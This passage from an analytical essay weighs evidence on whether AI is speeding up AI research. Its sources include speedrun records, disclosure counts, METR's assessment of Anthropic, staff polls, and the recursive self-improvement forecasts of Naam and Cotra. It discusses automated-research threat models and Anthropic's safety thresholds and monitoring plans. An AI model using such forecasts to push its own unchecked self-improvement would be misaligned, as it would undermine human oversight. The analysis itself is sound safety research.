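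The record also gives an estimate of β, but the estimate depends on the starting point. Between training times of about 3 minutes and 1.5 minutes, each 1% gain consistently took about 16 hours of work. METR infers that β is close to zero in this range, which would make r enormous. But before contributors ran out of known techniques to import, each 1% gain had cost only about $200, less than a tenth of what it cost later. METR doubts that the work needed per 1% gain would stay constant over a wider range. The two contributors said that remaining ideas were getting scarcer, but that better tools and intuition made up for it.

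AI agents share credit with a person for four of the 77 improvements in the official records. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate, though randomly chosen human records from the same period look much the same. One agent, Station, found that the program had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. The records omit failed attempts and the agents' compute use, so they can't show whether the agents were cheaper than people.

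Prime Intellect did disclose its compute for an earlier attempt at the step-counting version. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that two agents used 14,000 chip-hours to make about 10,000 runs in two weeks. The better agent reached 2,930 steps, against 2,990 for the best human entry at the time. The company now uses a later, unconfirmed claim of 2,600 as the human record. If that claim is correct, humans have since overtaken the agent, which fits the apple-picking model.

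### Public discovery rates

If AI labour is already plentiful, fields that need mostly thinking should have sped up more than fields that depend on slow experiments. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for such changes in public records, taking January 2026 as the point where AI's effects might begin to show.

| Measure | Before 2026 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws disclosed in cURL, a data-transfer program | 9 in 2025 | 36 by 24 June |
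| Security flaws disclosed in OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August |
| New combinatorics papers per month | 368 on average in 2025 | 743 in July |
| Strength of the chess program Stockfish | About 50 rating points a year since 2013 | No sign of acceleration |

The first two rows are the clearest evidence of acceleration, but the counts overstate its value. Across all software, disclosed flaws rose 45% in the first half of 2026, while flaws that attackers are known to have used rose only 10%. The gap may exist because attackers take longer to use the new flaws.

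Mathematics is harder to judge. METR warns that the number of papers does not measure discovery. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, found that a set of papers from a large preprint site do not seem to contain more figures, tables or theorems than before. METR also counted three problems from well-known lists that researchers solved with AI help in 2026, but calls this weak evidence.

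None of METR's seven data series on algorithms, including Stockfish and NanoGPT, shows a clear change. This is surprising because these are software problems with automatic scores, where we would expect an early acceleration if AI research is like software. METR suggests that people may have spent more money looking for security flaws, that AI may be worse at optimisation, that companies may keep their improvements secret, or that the data may be poor. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR expects some mistakes to remain.

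The number of separate problems may also matter. People looking for security flaws can choose among thousands of programs that few others have examined closely, whereas every Stockfish developer works on one program that has been tuned for over a decade. Extra labour would then produce much more progress in security, which in the Jones equation means a higher λ. A company's training recipe is more like Stockfish. If this explanation is right, the jump in disclosed flaws is a poor guide to how much automated researchers would improve AI.

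Faster AI progress would be only weak evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, either. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI capability, apparently because of reasoning models. A new training approach can speed up progress even if people invented it without AI.

### Natural experiments

Some companies have far less compute than their rivals. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent less than a twentieth as much on research compute as OpenAI had in 2024. If such a company nearly keeps up, ideas would seem to matter more than chips. But a follower can learn from the leaders, so its success partly reflects their experiments.

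A fairer test would count useful new methods instead of measuring model quality, and record who found each one first. Ho and Whitfill suggest checking whether progress comes mostly from organisations with a lot of compute or repeatedly from the same researchers. The speedrun is a small example of the second pattern. Contributors commonly worked on a single chip, and 10 of the 38 made 90% of the total speedup. Those ten may have had better ideas or just more free time.

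A new data centre gives a company a sudden increase in compute while its staff stays about the same. The rate of improvement should rise within months if research is limited by compute, and change little if it is limited by ideas. But companies order data centres because they plan larger training runs, and some algorithms work better in larger runs, so efficiency could jump even if compute for experiments had never been scarce. Outsiders also see only the finished model, months later, and don't know when each improvement was made.

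Companies paused some large training runs during 2026. A pause leaves the researchers and their small trials in place, so a company limited by ideas should keep accumulating improvements and release a model that is back on the old trend soon after it restarts. A company limited by compute should fall behind, because nobody could confirm the new ideas at full size. The difference would be hard to detect. If efficiency triples each year, a month without any progress would leave it only about 9% below trend, and estimates of the yearly gain differ by far more than that.

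A pause also changes several things at once. Stopping only the final runs could increase the compute available for experiments by up to about 11%, if final runs take a tenth of research compute. If the company stopped for safety reasons, it may also have restricted its agents or moved researchers to safety work, which would cut research labour. A company could learn something from its own pause if it logged how many chips and people each project had before and after, but an outsider who sees only the announcement can't.

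### What outsiders have asked companies to publish

Much of the uncertainty exists only because companies keep ordinary business figures private. Cunningham and colleagues list data that they think companies could share. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures and rates how feasible and commercially sensitive they are. RAND's *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI companies don't systematically report how much compute they give to AI-directed experiments or how much model improvement comes from AI-generated ideas.

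The list below ranks the requests by how far each would narrow the dispute over the two comparisons.

1. Results from trials with randomised budgets. These would measure σ, λ and the shares directly, but companies are the least likely to provide them.
2. Research spending on staff, experiments and AI researchers, year by year. This would replace Whitfill and Wu's assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute, and it would improve estimates of r. The split by use is essential. Chan, Padarath and colleagues treat a rising share of spending on compute as a possible sign of automation, but the share also rises if a company simply runs more experiments.
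3. Training compute for models since 2024, and efficiency gains measured at several model sizes. These would show how fast A is growing and whether gains depend on scale.
4. The returns to spending on people, agents and mixed teams on real training problems, and the share of technical advances that began with an AI system's idea. These bear on how strongly AI capability raises research effort.
5. Headcounts, staff surveys and records of how researchers spend their time. Chan, Padarath and colleagues consider surveys highly feasible, but staff can misjudge their own productivity, and headcount can change for reasons that have nothing to do with AI.

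Companies may not want competitors to see the second item. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments collect such figures confidentially and perhaps publish only industry totals. Those totals would be enough to improve estimates of r, but they would be much less useful for estimating σ, because that estimate depends on how individual companies respond to changing prices.

The last table links each observation to the parameter it would change.

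| Observation | Parameter | Result that favours the software-like comparison | Result that favours the experimental-science comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from doubling staff and compute together | λ | Close to 2-fold | Much less than 2-fold |
| Gain from ten times the labour on the same chips | σ | Over 3-fold, if λ is near 1 | Under 2-fold, if λ is near 1 |
| Chips' share of research spending as chips get cheaper | σ | Rises | Falls |
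| Smallest trial that settles a question as efficiency rises | θ | Shrinks in step with efficiency | Stays the same size |
| Ranking of methods in small and large runs | θ and the response of capability to efficiency | The same at every size | Changes with size |
| Labour needed for each further 1% gain | β | Gives little guidance, since β differs widely between kinds of software | Rises steadily |
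| Yearly growth in efficiency, staff, chips and AI researchers | r | Gives little guidance, since r can be on either side of 1 | Gives little guidance, since a value above 1 may not be enough |
| Gains from better agents on the same chips | Response of research effort to capability | Keep growing as agents improve | Flatten unless the agents get more chips |
| Efficiency of the first model after a pause in large runs | σ and serial time | Back on the old trend | Below the old trend |

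## Reading the speed-up reported inside AI companies

Outsiders have now seen many of these private figures at one company, Anthropic. METR staff spent 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up research there, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, though companies have given it free use of their models.

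### What METR saw and found

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reprints METR's summary of the data. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of efficiency gains in pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute, headcounts, spending on AI agents, and records of which staff had produced which gains. It also interviewed about 15 people. Anthropic held back a few items it considered too sensitive.

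METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). After weighing all its evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

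The result depends a lot on models that the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which finished training in July, August–September and September–October. Anthropic's own document on its Haiku 5.5 model had put the speed-up at 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes its higher figure to the inclusion of newer models. Mowshowitz says that someone who looked only at released models could argue for a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and no other change in the rate. The three unreleased models make that argument hard to defend, but they all finished training within about four months, which is a short period for judging whether a trend has changed permanently.

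METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. But compute for experiments is a separate input. If Anthropic's experiment compute grew faster than before, it may explain part of the speed-up that would otherwise be attributed to AI labour.

METR tentatively estimates that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* summarises the reasoning METR could share. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up, but none of them explains why it has lasted. That is reasonable, since a single breakthrough usually speeds up progress only temporarily. Staff told METR that AI mostly helps people do research and that its fully autonomous contributions are still small, though METR saw signs that they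 will soon matter more.

METR also looked for anything that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, including limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute and data. It found no clear bottleneck, but it isn't confident in that conclusion because its understanding changed several times as it got more detailed information. The finding is even weaker evidence for a forecast that assumes fixed hardware, because Anthropic keeps buying chips. Experiments might not be holding the company back now, but they might soon after it stopped buying.

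### How much of this outsiders can check

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose this and say whether its conclusions depended on the removed evidence, which they did. METR admits that readers have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's own team disagreed about some of them.

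Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. He also said many of METR's conclusions match his own. His agreement is not an independent check, because Anthropic supplied the data, but the finding that its research had doubled in speed was awkward for a company that had called for the industry to slow down.

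The AECI is limited to tasks whose answers a computer or a marking scheme can check, which is where AI training improves performance most easily. METR adds that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. It also says 1.9 may be too low, because some growth rates seem to have risen further recently and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effect on real work.

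### From a staff poll to a parameter

Anthropic's staff think AI has changed their work much more than the index has changed. In informal Slack polls in October, users of the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, on average. The Indian Express reports that this was double the figure staff had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

If we take both figures at face value, we can estimate how much of a productivity gain passes through to the company's progress:

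pass-through = ln 1.9 ÷ ln 12 = 0.64 ÷ 2.48 ≈ 0.26

A 1% rise in staff productivity would then speed up progress by about 0.26%. If σ is 1, the 0.26 corresponds to λ × s in the earlier equations, where s is labour's share.

METR considers the polls very weak evidence. People answered quickly and without much thought, and a person who finishes their own tasks 12 times as fast doesn't make the company 12 times as fast. In a May report on a survey of AI use, METR (2026) had already noted that surveys tend to show larger productivity gains than field experiments, though nobody knows how much larger. It still thinks surveys are worth running, because they are cheap and can cover questions that experiments can't. Also in May, METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports and criticised its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

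If staff overstate their gains, 0.26 is too low. Other evidence suggests a minimum gain. Anthropic reported that contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI, and Thomas Kwa argued in one of METR's *Notes* that this implies a gain of more than 2-fold for individual researchers. A simple calculation gives about the same number. If coding is a third of a researcher's work, and the elasticity of substitution between coding and the rest is 1, eight times the code doubles output, since 8^(1/3) = 2.

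The next table shows how the pass-through changes with each assumption.

| Assumption | Speed-up of progress | Gain in productivity | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's central figure and the October poll | 1.9 | 12 | 0.26 |
| Only the 80% that METR attributes to AI | 1.7 | 12 | 0.22 |
| Bottom of METR's wider range | 1.3 | 12 | 0.11 |
| Top of METR's wider range | 3 | 12 | 0.44 |
| Productivity reported with Mythos 5 | 1.9 | 6 | 0.36 |
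| Staff are really 4 times as productive | 1.9 | 4 | 0.46 |
| Staff are really twice as productive | 1.9 | 2 | 0.93 |
| Algorithms alone, if they bring half of normal progress | 2.8 | 12 | 0.41 |

The Mythos 5 row may be a fairer match than the first row. The 1.9 figure covers a whole year, and staff reported a 12-fold gain only at the end of that year.

### What 0.26 would mean for each comparison

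Suppose that 0.26 is right, and that AI makes the same researchers think faster, so they duplicate no more work than before. With equal shares for labour and experiment compute, a 12-fold gain in labour raises research effort 5-fold if σ is 2, 3.5-fold if σ is 1, and 1.8-fold if σ is 0.5. The observed gain of 1.9-fold is close to the result for a σ of 0.5. At face value, this supports the comparison with experimental science. The comparison with software could still be right if much of the extra work is wasted, since a σ of 2 with a λ of 0.4 also gives 1.9.

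However, the AECI rises with training compute as well as with better algorithms, and METR found that training compute had not started growing faster, so all of the acceleration must come from algorithms. If algorithms contributed half of normal progress, as Davidson and Houlden assume, they must now contribute 1.4 of the 1.9, which is 2.8 times as much as before. That is above the twofold ceiling for a σ of 0.5 and equal shares. Even if AI caused only 80% of the speed-up, it would have made algorithms improve about 2.4 times as fast, which is still above the ceiling.

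This correction turns two numbers that fit a low σ into evidence against it. The low ceiling is still possible only if the true speed-up was about 1.6 or less, which is well within METR's range, or if something besides AI labour, such as faster growth in experiment compute, contributed more than METR thinks. A σ of 0.83 avoids this problem because its ceiling with equal shares is 32.

The correction also affects whether the loop sustains itself. If experiments get no cheaper, the pass-through must exceed β, which was 0.4 in the central forecasting run, for the loop to sustain itself. Progress would fade with a pass-through of 0.26, while 0.41 is almost exactly at the threshold. If θ is 1, the outcome depends on r instead.

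### Naam's doubts

Ramez Naam gave the sceptical reading on 27 September, several weeks before METR published. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, and he expects very fast progress compared with almost any other technology. But he sees no signs of acceleration in measured progress, and he thinks that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources and that companies may need better AI merely to avoid slowing down. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

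His estimate of the gap is plausible based on the older staff surveys. With labour's share at a third, those surveys implied about 3% more research effort per index point, while self-sustaining feedback would need 15%.

METR tested Naam's claim about acceleration more directly than he could, since it had scores for models he had never seen. For one company and for easily checked tasks, the claim now looks wrong. But a sceptic can fairly point out that a rate that has doubled once may not keep climbing. If Anthropic's progress doubled in pace and then held steady, AI gave research a large push, but the loop is still too weak to run by itself. METR's figure is an average over about a year, so it can't easily distinguish a single doubling from continued acceleration. The best evidence for continued acceleration is METR's remark that some growth rates had recently risen further, which outsiders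 can't examine.

METR did not measure the strength of the loop, or how much more research effort each gain in capability brings. The polls come closest to measuring this, but METR gives them little weight.

### Cotra's alarm

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calls the study the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years. She works at METR but had no part in it and did not see the unredacted version. She argues that if AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more.

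She works backwards from the result: training compute grew no faster than before, so algorithms must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as they used to. She widens this to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain. Researchers also need experiments. She assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally and combine with a σ of 1, so the gain in labour must be the square of the gain in algorithms, or 4- to 9-fold. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the gain needed today is larger than it was at the start. She settles on about 10-fold, with a lot of uncertainty, and notes that this is close to the 12-fold that staff report.

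She compares the effect to a bubble in which researchers get ten days for every day outside. Hiring ten times as many people would do far less.

If labour's share is a third instead of a half, the same argument requires the cube of the gain in algorithms, or 8- to 27-fold. The match with the poll therefore supports equal shares only if the poll is reliable.

METR's work addresses only some of her premises. It measured the doubling and examined whether AI was the main cause. METR thinks it was, but the evidence is not public. It did not test how labour and experiments combine, or whether each gain will speed up the next, which is the step that makes her conclusion so alarming. METR's weakly held finding of no clear bottleneck is compatible with her extrapolation to superintelligence within a year, which she calls naive, but doesn't establish it.

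Naam and Cotra agree that AI's help must keep growing to hold a faster pace, because faster progress makes further improvements harder to find more quickly. If β is 0.4 and the pass-through is 0.41, algorithms improving at 2.8 times their old pace would become about twice as hard to improve within a year, beyond what normal growth in staff and chips makes up for. Staff productivity would have to rise about fivefold in that year to hold the pace. Naam thinks such growth is unlikely to last, while Cotra thinks that AI has been delivering it.

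### Company counts of automated work

AI companies also publish measures of how much they use AI, which are easier to collect than measures of speed. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it.

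If the 26% took no human time and nothing else changed, research labour would become 1.35 times as productive (1 ÷ 0.74). To be 12 times as productive overall, staff would have to do the remaining 74% about nine times as fast. Most of the gain that staff report must therefore come from help with work that people still lead, which agrees with what METR heard in interviews.

Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended the curve and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with the research plausibly near full automation by the end of that year. At a steady 25 points every six months, Claude would do about half of the work by February 2027 and all of it by early 2028. But that pace would require the last quarter of the work to be as easy to hand over as the first, and the open-ended research tests suggest that the last part will be the hardest.

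The 100-fold rise in the share of OpenAI's research compute going to its coding agents measures the company's input and is only weak evidence of its output. The rise also can't be repeated, because the share must have started below 1%. If it started at 0.1%, it is now 10% and can rise at most another tenfold. Well before it reached 100%, agents would be taking chips from the experiments they are supposed to run. Further growth in AI labour therefore has to come mostly from new chips or from cheaper and better models. Naam reads OpenAI's data as a sign that the self-improvement loop is weak. That would be right if a hundredfold increase in agents had brought little extra progress. But the agents may also have been doing work that people could do with little effort, in which case a small gain would be weaker evidence about what later agents can add.

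### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic has committed to a definition of rapid acceleration in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules on which safeguards it needs at each level of AI capability. As Cotra describes the July 2026 version, a model crosses the threshold when Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to more compute or other inputs. Rodriguez says that by the time a model crosses this threshold, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

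In its August risk report, Anthropic said that it didn't believe its models had reached that line. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, in the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks the company has already met it. McCandlish promised that the company would report within weeks on how fast it is progressing and where it stands against the policy.

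Whether 1.9 counts as crossing the threshold depends on the baseline. METR compares the past year with March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much. METR says growth in its baseline period may have been unusually slow, in which case the ratio to the fastest rate would be lower than 1.9. But the policy also counts progress that Anthropic expects, and a company that finds no clear bottleneck for a year might reasonably expect a little more speed.

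The threshold is useful for safety planning, but crossing it would be weak evidence about which comparison is right. A company could double its pace with either a high or a low σ, as long as the ceiling is above the doubled pace.

### What another year of data would show

Suppose that staff productivity at Anthropic rises tenfold again by the end of 2027, and that ordinary staff and compute keep growing as they did before AI helped. The calculation starts with algorithms improving at 2.8 times their old pace, half of normal progress coming from algorithms, and β at 0.4. The table gives the overall pace at the end of the year and that year's gain on an index that, like Epoch AI's, used to rise 15 points a year. Last year's gain, at 1.9 times the old pace, would be about 28 points.

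| What limits research | Pace at the end of the year, relative to the old pace | Index points gained in the year |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas, with labour easily replacing experiments (σ = 2) | 2.5 | 34 |
| Neither alone (σ = 1) | 2.2 | 31 |
| Compute, so that extra labour adds nothing more | 1.4 | 24 |

If research is compute-bound, progress slows down while staff say they are more productive than ever. The pass-through for overall progress would fall from 0.26 to about 0.07, since a 120-fold gain in productivity would go with a pace only 1.4 times the old one. If research isn't compute-bound, the pace rises, but by much less than most people would expect from a tenfold gain in productivity, because the improvements keep getting harder.

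The scores alone probably couldn't settle it. METR's interval for the past year, 1.5 to 2.8, would correspond to 22 to 42 points, which includes every row of the table. A second year would narrow the interval, but a steep drop in the pace could also mean that β is higher than 0.4 and ideas ran out even though chips were plentiful. If Anthropic slows down on purpose, as its chief executive has asked the whole industry to do, the scores will flatten for a reason unrelated to σ or β.

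Buying more chips could also hide a compute bottleneck. If Anthropic adds experiment compute fast enough, its progress will keep accelerating even if compute limits its research, and its scores will look just like those of a company limited by ideas. To tell the two cases apart, METR or Anthropic would have to compare the pace of progress with the growth in experiment compute over the same months.
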